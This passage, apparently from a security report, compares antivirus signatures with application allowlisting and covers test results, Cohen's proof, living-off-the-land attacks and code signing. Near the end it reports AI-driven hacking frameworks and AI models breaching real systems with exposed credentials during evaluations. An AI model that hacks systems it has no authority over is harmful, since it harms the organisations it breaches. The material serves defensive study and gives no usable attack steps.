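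Massacci also cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which faulty sensor data led the aircraft's software to push the nose down while the pilots were trying to raise it. He describes this as the software denying them an administrative override. The comparison is loose because no access rule refused the pilots, but the crash shows that leaving a machine in its current state isn't always safe. In a catalogue of security measures, the US Department of Homeland Security tells organisations that run industrial plant to choose whether each system fails open or closed. Massacci complains that the catalogue doesn't explain how to choose.

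Different parts of one device can need to fail in different ways. For example, a hospital medicine cabinet might check each nurse's badge with a central server. If the network fails, a patient may die waiting for adrenaline if the cabinet stays locked, but someone may steal the opioids if every drawer unlocks. The hospital could let the adrenaline drawer fail open and the opioid drawer fail closed, and keep a recent copy of the staff list in the cabinet so that a lost connection matters less. For patient records, an emergency override can serve a similar purpose. Smith illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave, and sounds an alarm when they do.

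## Signature antivirus and the limits of listing known malware

Traditional antivirus software uses a blocklist of signatures, which are patterns that identify known pieces of malware. These signatures are unrelated to the digital signature on a certificate. Somebody has to find a piece of malware before anyone can list it, so the list is always somewhat out of date.

### Making and matching a signature

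The simplest signature is a malicious file's hash. It almost never matches a harmless file, but an attacker can evade it by changing a single byte, perhaps in text that nobody reads. A full list of hashes would also be very large. *17 security solutions for Windows 11 clients*, from the German testing laboratory AV-TEST, put the laboratory's collection at nearly a billion pieces of Windows malware in 2024, with 35 million added in the first half of that year. At 32 bytes each, their hashes would fill about 32 gigabytes.

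Antivirus companies therefore look for patterns that many versions of the same malware share:

1. The company obtains a sample, for example from a customer or from a computer it has set up as a trap.
2. An analyst or an automated tool picks out a sequence of bytes, such as the instructions that encrypt a victim's files.
3. The company searches a large collection of harmless files to make sure that none contains the sequence.
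4. It sends the sequence to its customers' computers, where the antivirus program looks for it in new files.

A signature that is too short causes false alarms. If the bytes in files were random, a given four-byte sequence would appear by chance in about one of every 4,300 files a million bytes long. Scanning 1.5 million harmless files of that size would produce about 350 false alarms. Bytes in real programs aren't random, and programs share a lot of code, so signatures have to be longer. *AntiViruses under the Microscope* (Botacin, Domingues and colleagues) reports that signatures in the free scanner ClamAV average 28 bytes. Very long signatures take up storage and slow the search.

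Botacin and colleagues describe modern signatures as "detection recipes". A signature might check that a file begins with the letters MZ, which mark a Windows program, then decode one section of the file and search it for a sequence of bytes. To estimate how much antivirus products still depend on such patterns, the researchers altered malware files one section at a time and submitted them to many antivirus engines. If changing one particular section made an engine miss the file, they inferred that a signature had matched there. About a third of detections disappeared this way, ranging from 25% to 40% across engines. This is an estimate, because an engine that uses machine learning could also depend heavily on one section.

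### Repacking

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the program when it starts. Software companies use packers to make their files smaller or harder to copy. Attackers use them to change the bytes of malware without changing what it does.

Suppose a signature consists of the bytes 10, 20, 30 and 40. An attacker's packer adds 1 to every byte of the malware and attaches a routine that subtracts 1 when the file is opened. The file on disk now contains 11, 21, 31 and 41, so the signature doesn't match it, but the original malware reappears in memory when the routine runs. The packer can add 2 for the next victim, which changes the file's bytes again.

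Antivirus programs can unpack a file before searching it if they recognise the packer. They can also run the file briefly in an emulator, a simulated computer where it can unpack itself without doing harm. Attackers can then switch to an unfamiliar packer or make the malware wait until the emulator stops. Some products may treat packing itself as suspicious. Botacin and colleagues found evidence suggesting this, in detections that depended on the sections common packers create. This shortcut risks false alarms about legitimate software that uses the same packers.

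### Cohen's proof

A more ambitious program might do without signatures and work out from a file's instructions whether it is a virus, meaning a program that spreads by copying itself into other programs. Fred Cohen, whose *Computer Viruses* (1987) reported some of the earliest experiments with viruses, proved that no program can do this correctly for every file. The proof, which Cohen sets out in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, starts by assuming that such a detector exists:

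1. Let *D* be a detector that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program *P* that contains a copy of *D* and uses it to examine *P* itself.
3. If *D* answers that *P* is a virus, *P* stops without infecting anything. *P* is then not a virus, and *D* was wrong.
4. If *D* answers that *P* is not a virus, *P* infects another program. *P* is then a virus, and *D* was wrong again.

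Either answer contradicts the assumption, so *D* can't exist. An antivirus company could correct the mistake by adding a signature for *P*, but that would create a new detector, *D*₂, and an attacker could use *D*₂ to build a new program that it misclassifies.

Chess and White proved a stronger result in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*. They described a virus that replaces part of itself with a randomly chosen routine each time it spreads. That routine could be any detector, placed where *P* holds *D*, so every detector is wrong about some possible copy of the virus. This is true even if the detector's designers have a sample of the virus to study.

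These proofs show that every detector makes at least one mistake or sometimes fails to answer, not that detection works badly in practice. A detector that was wrong only about *P* would be extremely useful. Evans (2017) draws a similar conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writing that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless".

The proofs also don't rule out blocking every virus if false alarms are acceptable. A program that calls every file a virus will never miss one, and it amounts to default-deny with an empty allowlist. A longer allowlist works because the computer only has to check whether a file's hash is on the list, which it can always do. A match doesn't establish that the file is harmless, however. Whoever compiles the list still has to judge each file, and Cohen's result applies to any program that helps them do it.

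### Ten antivirus engines in 2007

In *CloudAV* (2008), Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian proposed checking each new file with several companies' antivirus engines on a central server. They tested the idea on 7,220 malware samples that a security company had collected between November 2006 and November 2007. They gave ten engines the signatures available the day after collection ended and compared how many files of different ages each engine recognised.

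| Malware collected in the last | Average for one engine | Ten engines together |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 82% | 98% |
| Three months | 73.9% | 96.7% |
| Month | 63.1% | 95.0% |
| Week | 59.6% | 94.4% |
| Day | 52% | 88% |

The engines did much worse on recent malware, which customers were probably most likely to encounter. The figures for the last day are rough, because the collection grew by only about 20 files a day. Results also varied widely between companies. The best engines recognised 78.5% of the last week's malware and the worst 39.6%.

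Combining engines helped, but about one in 18 of the last week's malware files still escaped all ten. If the engines' failures had been unrelated, only about one in 18,000 would have. Presumably, malware that was new to one company was often new to the others, and a packer that hid a file from one engine could hide it from several.

Oberheide and colleagues measured the delay directly by checking a year of weekly signature updates from one company, McAfee. For the 5,147 samples that McAfee eventually recognised, an average of 48 days passed between the collection of a sample and the first update that recognised it. The other 2,073 samples were still unrecognised at the end of the year, so the typical delay for the whole collection was longer.

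Using more engines also produces more false alarms. The researchers gathered 12 harmless files, including printer drivers and password recovery tools, that at least one engine had flagged as malicious. When the system blocked any file flagged by a single engine, it blocked all 12 and recognised 97.7% of the malware. When it required flags from four engines, it blocked none of the 12 and still recognised 93.9%. Twelve files are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but the results show that an administrator would be trading some detection for fewer false alarms.

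### Fifty laptops in Montreal

Unlike CloudAV's test, a trial in Montreal from October 2011 to April 2012 included the people who use computers. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account. The researchers sold identical laptops to 50 volunteers, who agreed to use them normally for four months. Each laptop had monitoring tools and an antivirus product from Trend Micro, which helped pay for the study. Every month the volunteers brought in their laptops, and the researchers searched them for anything the antivirus had missed.

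The product detected 95 different threats on 19 of the laptops, and the researchers found another 20 on ten laptops. By this count, it stopped 95 of 115 threats, or 83%. Two laboratories that tested the same product in the same period reported rates of 98% and 99%.

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as threats. Twelve of the 20 missed threats were unwanted programs such as browser toolbars, seven were adware, which displays advertisements, and one was a fake antivirus program that demanded payment. Without the unwanted programs, the product's score rises to 92%. The researchers also changed their classification of two of the 20 files, which *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) had classified as clean.

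Months after the trial, Trend Micro's product still didn't flag any of the 19 files that the researchers had managed to capture, so late signatures don't explain most of these misses. Trend Micro may have decided that most of the files weren't harmful enough to block. An administrator might still want to keep toolbars off office computers, and a default-deny policy would do that without anyone having to classify them as malware.

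The trial was small, and one volunteer accounted for 28 of the 95 detections. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues acknowledged that some detections might have been false alarms and that their own tools might have missed some infections. The volunteers' accounts weren't reliable either, since only eight of the 15 reports connected with missed threats mentioned anything strange about the computer's behaviour.

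### What current products add

CloudAV and the Montreal trial describe products that are now well over a decade old. Current ones combine signatures with several other methods:

- A model trained by machine learning on known files estimates how likely a new file is to be harmful, so it can recognise a variant that matches no signature.
- A cloud service lets the antivirus program ask the company's servers about a file. The company can add information there without sending an update to every customer, and attackers can't study rules that stay on its servers.
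- Behaviour monitoring watches a program as it runs and intervenes if, for example, it starts encrypting large numbers of documents. Repacking doesn't help much here, since the malware still has to do the same things.

The order in which a product applies these methods varies. Botacin and colleagues found that when a user scanned a file with Avast, the program first checked whether it had already scanned that version. If not, it queried its server for the file's reputation, then searched for signatures and other warning signs on the computer, and sometimes ran the file in an emulator.

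*Malware Protection Test* (2026), by the testing organisation AV-Comparatives, gives some idea of what the additions achieve. In March 2026 AV-Comparatives tested 20 home antivirus products against 10,000 pieces of malware. It scanned the files with and without an internet connection, then ran any that a product had missed.

| Stage | Average caught | Average missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan without a connection | 91.2% | 880 |
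| Scan with a connection | 96.8% | 320 |
| Scan with a connection, then running the missed files | 99.79% | 21 |

The offline scan can use methods other than signatures, so signatures alone would probably have caught less than 91.2%. Products also differ in how much they rely on behaviour monitoring. In AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025), Check Point's product and mks_vir both stopped all 443 malware samples. Check Point's product stopped nearly 99% of them before they started running, while mks_vir stopped 61% before they started and the other 39% after they had begun to run.

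Most products raised few false alarms. In AV-Comparatives' test, the number ranged from two for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports on an AV-TEST trial of 14 products in March and April 2026, which used more than 12,000 pieces of malware and 1.5 million harmless files. Eight products caught all the malware, and 13 raised hardly any false alarms. The other product, from EnigmaSoft, raised 15 and blocked two legitimate programs.

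Antivirus companies use allowlists to help reduce false alarms. AV-Comparatives notes that some products may raise more false alarms offline because they can't check the cloud list of known harmless files. A product can therefore allow unknown files by default and still depend on an allowlist to correct false alarms.

### High scores and continuing infections

An antivirus product that scores 99.79% can still miss many threats in a large organisation. The Montreal volunteers met 115 threats in four months, or about seven per person per year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 users would face about 69,000 threats a year, and a product that stopped 99.79% of them would miss about 145. This is a rough estimate, because the volunteers may not resemble today's office workers.

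The choice of malware also affects the score. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products at the beginning of March, so antivirus companies had about a month to learn of even the newest samples. But it also made the test harder by dropping some samples that every product detected, starting with the oldest. AV-TEST included 500 encounters with brand-new malware, and most products still stopped all of it. Delay therefore seems to matter much less than it did in 2007, at least for malware that testers can find. In its *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026), AV-Comparatives warns that a perfect score means only that a product blocked all the widespread samples in the test.

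Targeted attacks get past antivirus products more often than common threats do. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) tested each of 11 home products against 75 common threats and 25 targeted attacks. The products let through 1.3% of the common threats and 9.5% of the targeted attacks. Webroot's product missed ten of the 26 targeted attacks that succeeded, but only Kaspersky's and Malwarebytes' products stopped all 25 they faced. In half of the successful targeted attacks, the product did not detect the attacker's initial entry.

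The testers had used free, publicly available hacking tools and had written no new malware. SE Labs explains that real attackers can also combine familiar tools with steps that look harmless individually. For example, someone posing as technical support might persuade an employee to share a screen and install a legitimate remote-control program. A signature that blocked this program would also stop the company's real support staff from using it.

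A list of known malware is no longer enough by itself, and the repeated headlines announcing that antivirus is dead were right if they meant that. *Malware detection is hard* (2022), by an analyst at the antivirus company G DATA, objects to the headlines because products have used more than file patterns for at least two decades. Signatures also still contribute a good share of detections, and Botacin and colleagues consider them the fastest way to respond once someone has identified a new threat. Products that include signatures stop nearly all common malware, so a company that removed its antivirus because it can miss a targeted attack would expose itself to common attacks too.

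### Distrusting rare files

A reputation system judges a file partly by how many computers have it and how long it has been in circulation. An attacker who repacks malware into a new version for each victim avoids the signature, but each version then exists on only one computer, and its rarity can make it suspicious.

According to AVLab's *Assessment of effectiveness of protection against in-the-wild threats in the Windows environment* (2025), some products block a downloaded file until the cloud service has finished analysing it, while others let an unpopular file run but watch its behaviour. The first approach is close to default-deny, with the antivirus company maintaining the allowlist. The second is still default-allow, though with more scrutiny of unfamiliar files.

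Refusing every rare file would cause many false denials, because harmless files that exist on only one machine far outnumber malicious ones. A small developer's new program is as rare on the day of its release as freshly repacked malware. Holding a file for a short check is much less disruptive. When Oberheide and colleagues monitored 50 computers in a university laboratory for a month, they recorded about 615,000 program launches but only 1,300 different programs. If the system remembered its verdicts, only about one launch in 470 would have waited for an analysis, which took an engine 1.3 seconds on average.

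The check requires a connection. In AV-Comparatives' scans, Panda's product detected 88.2% of the malware online and 56.1% offline. Oberheide and colleagues let each organisation decide how an offline computer should handle files that the server has never analysed. A strict organisation could block new programs until the connection returned, while a more permissive one could let the antivirus software on the computer decide.

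## Application allowlisting and how well it stops malware

Application allowlisting, also called application control, lets only approved programs, libraries and scripts run on a computer. Repacking malware for each victim does not help an attacker get past it, because the new version is not on the list either. But someone has to keep the list up to date with all the legitimate software the organisation runs, including every update.

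The NIST handbook *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) strongly recommends application allowlisting for computers at high risk. It describes allowlisting as generally infeasible for home and small office computers, which nobody manages centrally. For ordinary corporate machines, it advises weighing the security benefit against the disruption and warns that the work will need dedicated staff.

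### What happens when a file tries to run

Suppose an employee receives a program disguised as an invoice and double-clicks it:

1. Windows receives the request to start the program. The allowlisting software intercepts the request before any of the program's instructions run.
2. The software checks whether its policy covers this type of file.
3. It works out the file's identifiers, such as its location, its hash and its publisher. The publisher's name comes from the file's digital signature, if it has one.
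4. It looks for a matching entry on the allowlist.
5. If it finds one, the program starts. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request.
6. A program that has started will ask Windows to load libraries, and the software repeats the check for each library if its policy covers them.

Many of the gaps in practice come from the second step. Most products can check at least some libraries, scripts, macros and browser plug-ins as well as program files, but Sedgewick and colleagues found that the level of control varies widely. Some products can approve or refuse individual scripts, while others can only allow or refuse a whole scripting language, generally by blocking the program that runs it. If an administrator leaves libraries unchecked, an attacker can put a malicious library where a listed program will load it, and the library's code then runs inside that program.

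Allowlisting software can be set to block a file that is on neither an allowlist nor a blocklist, ask the user about it, or let it run. Letting it run is default-allow, so a company can install an allowlisting product on every computer and still have the same policy it had with antivirus software. If the software asks, the protection depends on the user's judgment, and an employee who has just double-clicked what looks like an invoice will probably allow it to open.

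### Identifying a file

Each identifier has different weaknesses, and those that are harder to bypass tend to need more upkeep. The table follows the comparison by Sedgewick and colleagues.

| Identifier | What defeats it | When the entry needs changing |
|---|---|---|
| Path (the folder the file is in) | Anyone who can write to the folder can add a malicious file | When a program moves to another folder |
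| File name | An attacker gives malware the name of a common program | When a program's name changes |
| File size | An attacker makes the malicious file the same length | Whenever an update changes the size |
| Publisher | Old versions with known flaws still match, as does anything else the publisher has signed | When the company adopts a new publisher, or a publisher changes its signing key |
| Hash | No different file will match, but a listed file may itself have flaws | At every update |

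A path rule can be reasonably strong if only administrators can write to the folder it permits. On a well-managed Windows computer, ordinary users can't add files to the main program folders, so a rule that permits everything in them allows only what an administrator has installed. The same rule is worthless if employees have administrative rights, because any malware they start can copy itself into those folders. A rule that permits a user's download folder is worthless in either case.

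Hash rules take much more upkeep than publisher rules. Suppose an office uses 100 programs with ten files each, and each program gets a monthly update that changes all its files. Hash rules would need 12,000 new entries a year. Publisher rules would need none, unless the office bought software from a new company or an existing publisher changed its key. The office should also delete old hashes, because otherwise an attacker can run an old version of a program and exploit a flaw that a later update fixed.

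Sedgewick and colleagues judged that combining publisher and hash generally identifies files most accurately, but acknowledged that doing so can be a significant burden. They would not rely on file names or sizes alone. Publisher rules can also fail because attackers sometimes obtain valid signatures. Microsoft has described malware with a valid signature from a company called TrustConnect Software.

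### Building the list and keeping it current

An organisation can build an allowlist by buying a vendor's records of known good software and adding its own in-house programs. Alternatively, it can scan a clean computer, meaning an installation that no user has ever touched, and approve everything on it. Any malware already on that computer would be approved too.

Before enforcing the list, administrators usually run the software in audit mode, which lets unlisted files run but logs them. Administrators can then add the legitimate files to the list so that enforcement won't block them. Audit mode doesn't stop attacks, and three months of logs will probably not include a program that runs once a year.

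Updates are the main continuing difficulty. When a supplier fixes a security flaw, an allowlist based on hashes blocks the corrected program until someone approves it. Until then, the organisation must either keep running the flawed version or stop work. Sedgewick and colleagues suggest testing how a product handles updates before buying it, and they would consider rejecting one that administrators had to switch off to install security updates.

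Most products let administrators get round the problem by naming a trusted updater, such as the program that distributes patches. Every file the updater installs or changes goes on the list automatically. This is close to Poynter's proposal to list sources instead of files, and it has the same weakness if an attacker takes over the updater. Administrators can also trust particular publishers, people or network folders in this way. Some products also consult a reputation service, an option that CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, includes in its planning guide. An allowlist that uses such a service goes back to relying partly on somebody else's knowledge of malware.

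### Living off the land

An attacker can also avoid bringing any new program. Attacking with programs that are already installed and trusted is known as living off the land. A typical case on Windows might go like this:

1. An employee opens a shortcut file attached to an email. It contains a command that starts PowerShell, a scripting tool supplied with Windows, and hands it a line of instructions.
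2. The allowlisting software checks PowerShell. The file is in the Windows folder, has the expected hash and carries Microsoft's signature, so it starts.
3. PowerShell follows the instructions, which fetch a longer script from the attacker's server and run it in memory.
4. The script sends copies of the employee's documents to the attacker.

A more exact identifier would not help, because the file really was PowerShell. The harmful instructions reached PowerShell as data. Every interpreter, a program that carries out instructions it receives as data, creates this problem. To the operating system, an interpreter opening a script looks much like a word processor opening a letter.

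Blocking PowerShell entirely would disrupt companies' own administrators, who use it every day. A less drastic remedy is to have the interpreter check each script with the allowlisting software before running it. MITRE's *Execution Prevention*, part of a widely used catalogue of attacks and defences, pairs application control with this kind of script blocking. It also mentions PowerShell's Constrained Language Mode, which lets scripts use basic commands but blocks many of the Windows functions that malware needs. Script checking works only if the interpreter's developers built it in; otherwise, allowing the interpreter in effect allows any script written for it.

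Microsoft also publishes a blocklist for use within an allowlist. It names legitimate programs that attackers can use to get round application control, and organisations are supposed to block the ones they don't need. One example is MSBuild, which developers use to build software and which can run code contained in a project file. The blocklist is necessary because companies commonly approve everything that comes with Windows instead of choosing among thousands of files. It makes exceptions to that broad approval, much as the Multics entry admitted everyone on a project except Smith. Like any blocklist, it will always be somewhat out of date.

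CISA's guide describes another approach, in which administrators list permitted behaviour as well as permitted files. If an application routinely starts other programs or writes to the disk, the rules allow it. A company could therefore let its word processor open documents but not start PowerShell. The company then has to find out what each application normally does, which is more work than listing the applications.

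### The Australian 85% figure

The best-known number in favour of allowlisting comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also advises on computer security. ASD's *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012) reports that in at least 85% of the intrusions ASD responded to in 2011, the attackers used unsophisticated techniques that four measures would have mitigated "as a package". The measures were application allowlisting, patching applications, patching operating systems and limiting administrative privileges. People often quote the number as showing that a few simple measures stop 85% of attacks, which is a broader claim than the original.

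The 85% figure doesn't measure how much allowlisting contributes. Suppose an attacker exploits an old flaw in a document reader to install a program. Patching the reader would have stopped the intrusion, and so would an allowlist that blocked the program. If all of the 85% were like this, an organisation that already patched promptly would have gained nothing from allowlisting, and vice versa. ASD gave no breakdown showing how many were.

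The figure is also a judgement about what would have happened. ASD didn't compare organisations that had the four measures with organisations that didn't. Its analysts did have good evidence to judge from. According to DSD (2012), a companion document under the agency's former name, the advice drew on incident response, vulnerability assessments and test break-ins across the Australian government. The same document cautions that no single strategy can prevent malicious activity. ASD expected the four measures together to protect against attackers of low to moderate skill.

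Later versions changed what the percentage measured. ASD's *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions* refers to 85% of the intrusion *techniques* that its operations centre responds to, and iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies* repeated that wording. The percentage of techniques stopped can be very different from the percentage of intrusions stopped. If 85 of 100 intrusions used one common technique and the other 15 each used a different one, measures that stopped only the common technique would stop 85% of the intrusions but only one of the 16 techniques, or about 6%.

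### A hundred attacks on paper

A more recent analysis does separate out allowlisting. AppControl.AI, a company that sells allowlisting tools for Windows, went through the 231 threat reports that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint published in 2025. It discarded those that didn't involve running code on Windows computers, lacked technical detail or concerned other systems, which left 100. For each one, the company judged whether the attack would have succeeded against an allowlist. Oppalfens (2026), in *Every Microsoft DfE 2025 Attack Campaign Blocked*, gives the results:

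| What the allowlist checks | Threats that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Workstations: programs, libraries and scripts | 0 |
| Workstations: programs and libraries | 11 |
| Workstations: programs and scripts | 11 |
| Workstations: programs only | 22 |
| Servers: programs, libraries and scripts | 6 |

Checking program files alone stopped 78 of the threats. Of the 22 that remained, 11 depended on scripts and the other 11 on libraries, so adding only one of these two checks would halve the number that get through. Script control may deserve to come first, because nine of the 11 script-dependent threats were actual attack campaigns, compared with four of the 11 that depended on libraries. A follow-up from the same company, *Script based attacks remained a real-world challenge in 2025*, adds that campaigns relying entirely on scripts appeared in Microsoft's reports almost every month.

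Oppalfens takes the zero as evidence that even attackers who live off the land eventually have to run some untrusted code. If so, the interpreter problem justifies checking scripts but not abandoning allowlisting. The result fits how allowlisting works, but it deserves less confidence than a measured zero would.

AppControl.AI has an obvious interest in the result. Microsoft only described the attacks, and the vendor decided which of them an allowlist would have stopped. This weakens Oppalfens's argument that using Microsoft's reports makes the measurement objective. No one ran the attacks against a real computer. The analysis also assumes a policy with no careless entries, no forgotten trusted updater and no malware already on the list. Even if the 100 reports were a random sample of attacks, finding no successful ones would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

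The selection also excluded attacks that allowlisting can't affect. If a criminal tricks an employee into revealing a password and reads the company's email through a browser, the criminal runs no program on the company's computers, so a report about the attack wouldn't have been among the 100. Attackers in 2025 mostly didn't face allowlists, and would adapt if most companies adopted them. Threat reports also don't show how many false denials the same policy would have caused.

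The six threats that succeeded on servers exploited flaws in server applications that were already running with full system privileges. Sedgewick and colleagues pointed out that most allowlisting products check files in storage but do nothing about changes to a program in memory. Code Red had exploited the same gap in 2001. Servers are more exposed to it than workstations because they accept requests from strangers, and a flaw in one program can be enough for an attack to succeed.

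### Trials with people

In 2012, Gates, Li and colleagues tried a form of allowlisting for people who manage their own computers. Their program, CodeShield, is designed to block all code that the user didn't ask for, and it relies on the user to make the important security decisions. The researchers had 38 people run it on their own laptops for six weeks and concluded that the design was usable and promising.

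The CodeShield study is some evidence that volunteers can live with default-deny, contrary to the view that only tightly managed companies can. It didn't compare CodeShield with antivirus software, since all 38 participants ran CodeShield, and it was too small to do so. If they encountered threats at the same rate as the Montreal volunteers, 38 people would encounter about 30 in six weeks. An antivirus product that stopped 83% of them, as the one in Montreal did, would miss about five, so even a perfect allowlist could have prevented only about five more infections than the antivirus product.

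None of the evidence described here comes from a controlled trial, randomised or otherwise, that compared allowlisting with antivirus software among similar groups of people doing their normal work. Such a trial would now have to be large. At the estimated rate of 145 missed threats a year among 10,000 users, about 700 people would have to use antivirus software alone for a year before it missed ten. Targeted attacks would be worth including, but they are too rare for most companies to wait for. Researchers could stage them, but the results would then depend on how the researchers expected attackers to behave.

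For now, the case for allowlisting rests mainly on how it works, supported by expert judgement about past attacks. It is easy to verify that a file with an unlisted hash doesn't run, but much less certain how often this would have stopped an attack.

### Adoption in the Australian government

ASD later expanded the four measures to the Essential Eight, which still include application control. It grades organisations on each measure from Maturity Level 0 to Level 3. Since July 2022, Level 2 has been compulsory for the roughly half of government bodies that are not separate corporations.

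ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports how many government bodies had reached Level 2 or higher for application control:

| Financial year | Share at Level 2 or higher |
|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57% |
| 2023–24 | 36% |
| 2024–25 | 48% |

The fall came after ASD made Level 2 harder to reach in November 2023. ASD began to require an annual review of the rules and the use of Microsoft's recommended blocklist, which had previously been required only at Level 3. Its reasons included the growth of living off the land and what it had learned from assessing organisations. Bodies that had an allowlist but hadn't taken these two steps dropped below Level 2, so the fall doesn't mean that a fifth of the government switched its allowlists off. Some of these bodies have since caught up.

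The first year's figure now looks too high, because up to 21% of the bodies had an allowlist that met the old standard but left known bypasses open, or that nobody had to review. The percentages are also self-reported. Participation in the survey was high, at 94%, but a body may not know about its own gaps, and it can count another control in place of a required one if it considers the protection equivalent.

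Even with a legal duty and free advice, about half of these bodies fall short. Outdated technology is part of the reason, since 59% of the bodies reported that it had affected their ability to carry out the Essential Eight. Upkeep is probably another. In a discussion among university security staff, Stoops (2017, *Endpoint Protection*) wrote that Ashland University had considered and rejected several allowlisting tools because of the problem of managing them. Stoops was replying to a colleague at Colby College, which had licences for 300 computers but had only ever got the software working on about 70. Two colleges are a small sample, but their complaint matches the NIST handbook's warning about dedicated staff.

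### Lists that someone else maintains

Most people who use default-deny for software have never written a rule. An iPhone generally runs only apps that Apple has checked and signed. Android phones install apps from Google's store by default, but the owner can permit other sources.

In 2015, Sedgewick and colleagues thought allowlisting might not be an option for phones that users manage themselves, because people want to install many apps quickly. They recognised that an app store run by an employer works as an allowlist. The employer approves an app once and puts it in the store, instead of configuring thousands of phones to recognise it. In a public app store, one approval covers hundreds of millions of phones, which answers much of the objection that each organisation has to compile its own list. However, the resulting list is very long, its maintainer can't know what any particular owner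 needs, and many of the apps on it would be out of place on a company phone.

Windows has moved partway toward allowlisting. According to text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026), Windows 11 automatically turns on Smart App Control on computers it classifies as good candidates. The feature blocks programs that are both unsigned and unknown. It treats libraries the same way, so an unsigned plug-in can fail to load while the rest of the application keeps working. This is default-deny with a broad allowlist, because a program can qualify through its reputation or signature without approval from the user or their organization.

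The feature works well for most consumers but causes too much friction for developers and businesses, whose computers often run unsigned code or code that few other people use. Businesses also have the most to lose from an attack, but because the free, ready-made list doesn't suit them, they have to write their own allowlist or go without one.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Cheap AI models have recently made attackers much more productive. In November, Johnson (2026) reported in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was seeing a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across many sectors. The attackers use what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which let an AI model choose a hacking tool, run it, study the result and decide what to try next.

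Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's view that none of the weaknesses involved are novel and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks differ from earlier ones in speed, cost and persistence. The frameworks search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures, although for now they are noisy and easy to detect.

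For workstations, this probably strengthens the case for allowlisting. If AI makes it cheaper to produce a new version of malware for every victim, signatures become less useful, while an allowlist still blocks each new version because it isn't listed. But exhaustive searching also makes careless entries more dangerous. A human attacker might not have the patience to check every entry in a company's allowlist for a program that runs unlisted instructions or a folder that anyone can write to, but software that costs almost nothing to run can do it overnight.

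Many of the attacks don't go through a workstation. Over the summer, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An allowlist doesn't stop someone from logging in with a valid password, though it may limit what they can run afterwards.

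Servers are the other weak point. In a laboratory test by the Dutch cyber security centre, a framework called Artex took over an outdated server running GitLab, a tool for managing software projects, in 35 minutes and for €2 (YAC News, *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says*, 2026). The server's allowlist would have included GitLab. AppControl.AI found that attacks on flawed but trusted server software could succeed even under full enforcement, and AI has now made finding such servers fast and cheap.

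Patching protects those servers better than allowlisting does, and it has become more urgent. On 1 December the NCSC warned of a step change in what AI can do, after two models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. Hash rules make it hard to patch that quickly if a person has to approve every new file. Companies that follow the advice will have more reason to rely on trusted updaters and publisher rules, and so to allow any software their suppliers sign.

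## Trusting software by its publisher

Publisher rules depend on code signing, which lets a computer check who released a program and whether anyone has changed it since. Attackers have several ways to get a trusted signature on malware.

### How a program gets its signature

Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, describe the system that Windows uses. It works roughly like this:

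1. The publisher generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one.
2. A certificate authority checks the publisher's identity and issues a certificate that ties the publisher's name to the public key.
3. When a program is ready for release, the publisher computes its hash and signs the hash with the private key.
4. The publisher sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result.
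5. The program goes out to customers with the signature, certificate and timestamp attached.
6. The customer's computer computes the hash again, checks it against the signature, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.

As with websites, the authority can revoke the certificate if somebody misuses the private key.

Code signing differs from website certificates mainly in its use of timestamps. A website can replace an expired certificate in minutes, but people keep programs for years and may run them on computers with no internet connection. A timestamp shows that the publisher signed the program while the certificate was still valid, so computers keep accepting the signature after the certificate expires. Malware authors can also timestamp their signatures, which then last just as long.

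### What a publisher rule lets in

An office that uses a publisher rule avoids most of the upkeep of hash rules, but it gives up control over which of the publisher's signed programs can run. If the office trusts a company because employees need its document reader, the rule also allows that company's remote-control tool and old, flawed versions of the reader. Windows lets administrators limit a publisher rule to one product and a minimum version, which blocks the old versions. But the publisher writes the product name and version number into the file before signing it, so a thief with the publisher's private key can write whatever values the rule requires.

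A publisher rule lets every file signed with the publisher's key run unless someone revokes the certificate. It is therefore an allowlist entry that applies a default-allow policy to that publisher's files. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2018) describes code signing as a "default-valid" system for this reason.

Some organisations go further and accept a valid signature from any publisher. Their allowlist includes everyone whose identity a trusted authority has ever accepted. When *Certified Malware* was published, Windows 10 shipped with trusted code-signing certificates from 14 authorities, and any of those authorities could issue a certificate in any publisher's name.

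A control also has to verify the signature, not just check that a file has one. Kim and colleagues made ten altered files by attaching signatures copied from other files to five pieces of ransomware that nearly every antivirus engine recognised. The signatures didn't match the files, so a proper check would have rejected them, but 34 antivirus products missed at least one of the ten. The researchers believe that the products save time by using signatures to decide which files to scan, and that many check the signatures incorrectly.

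### Stolen keys

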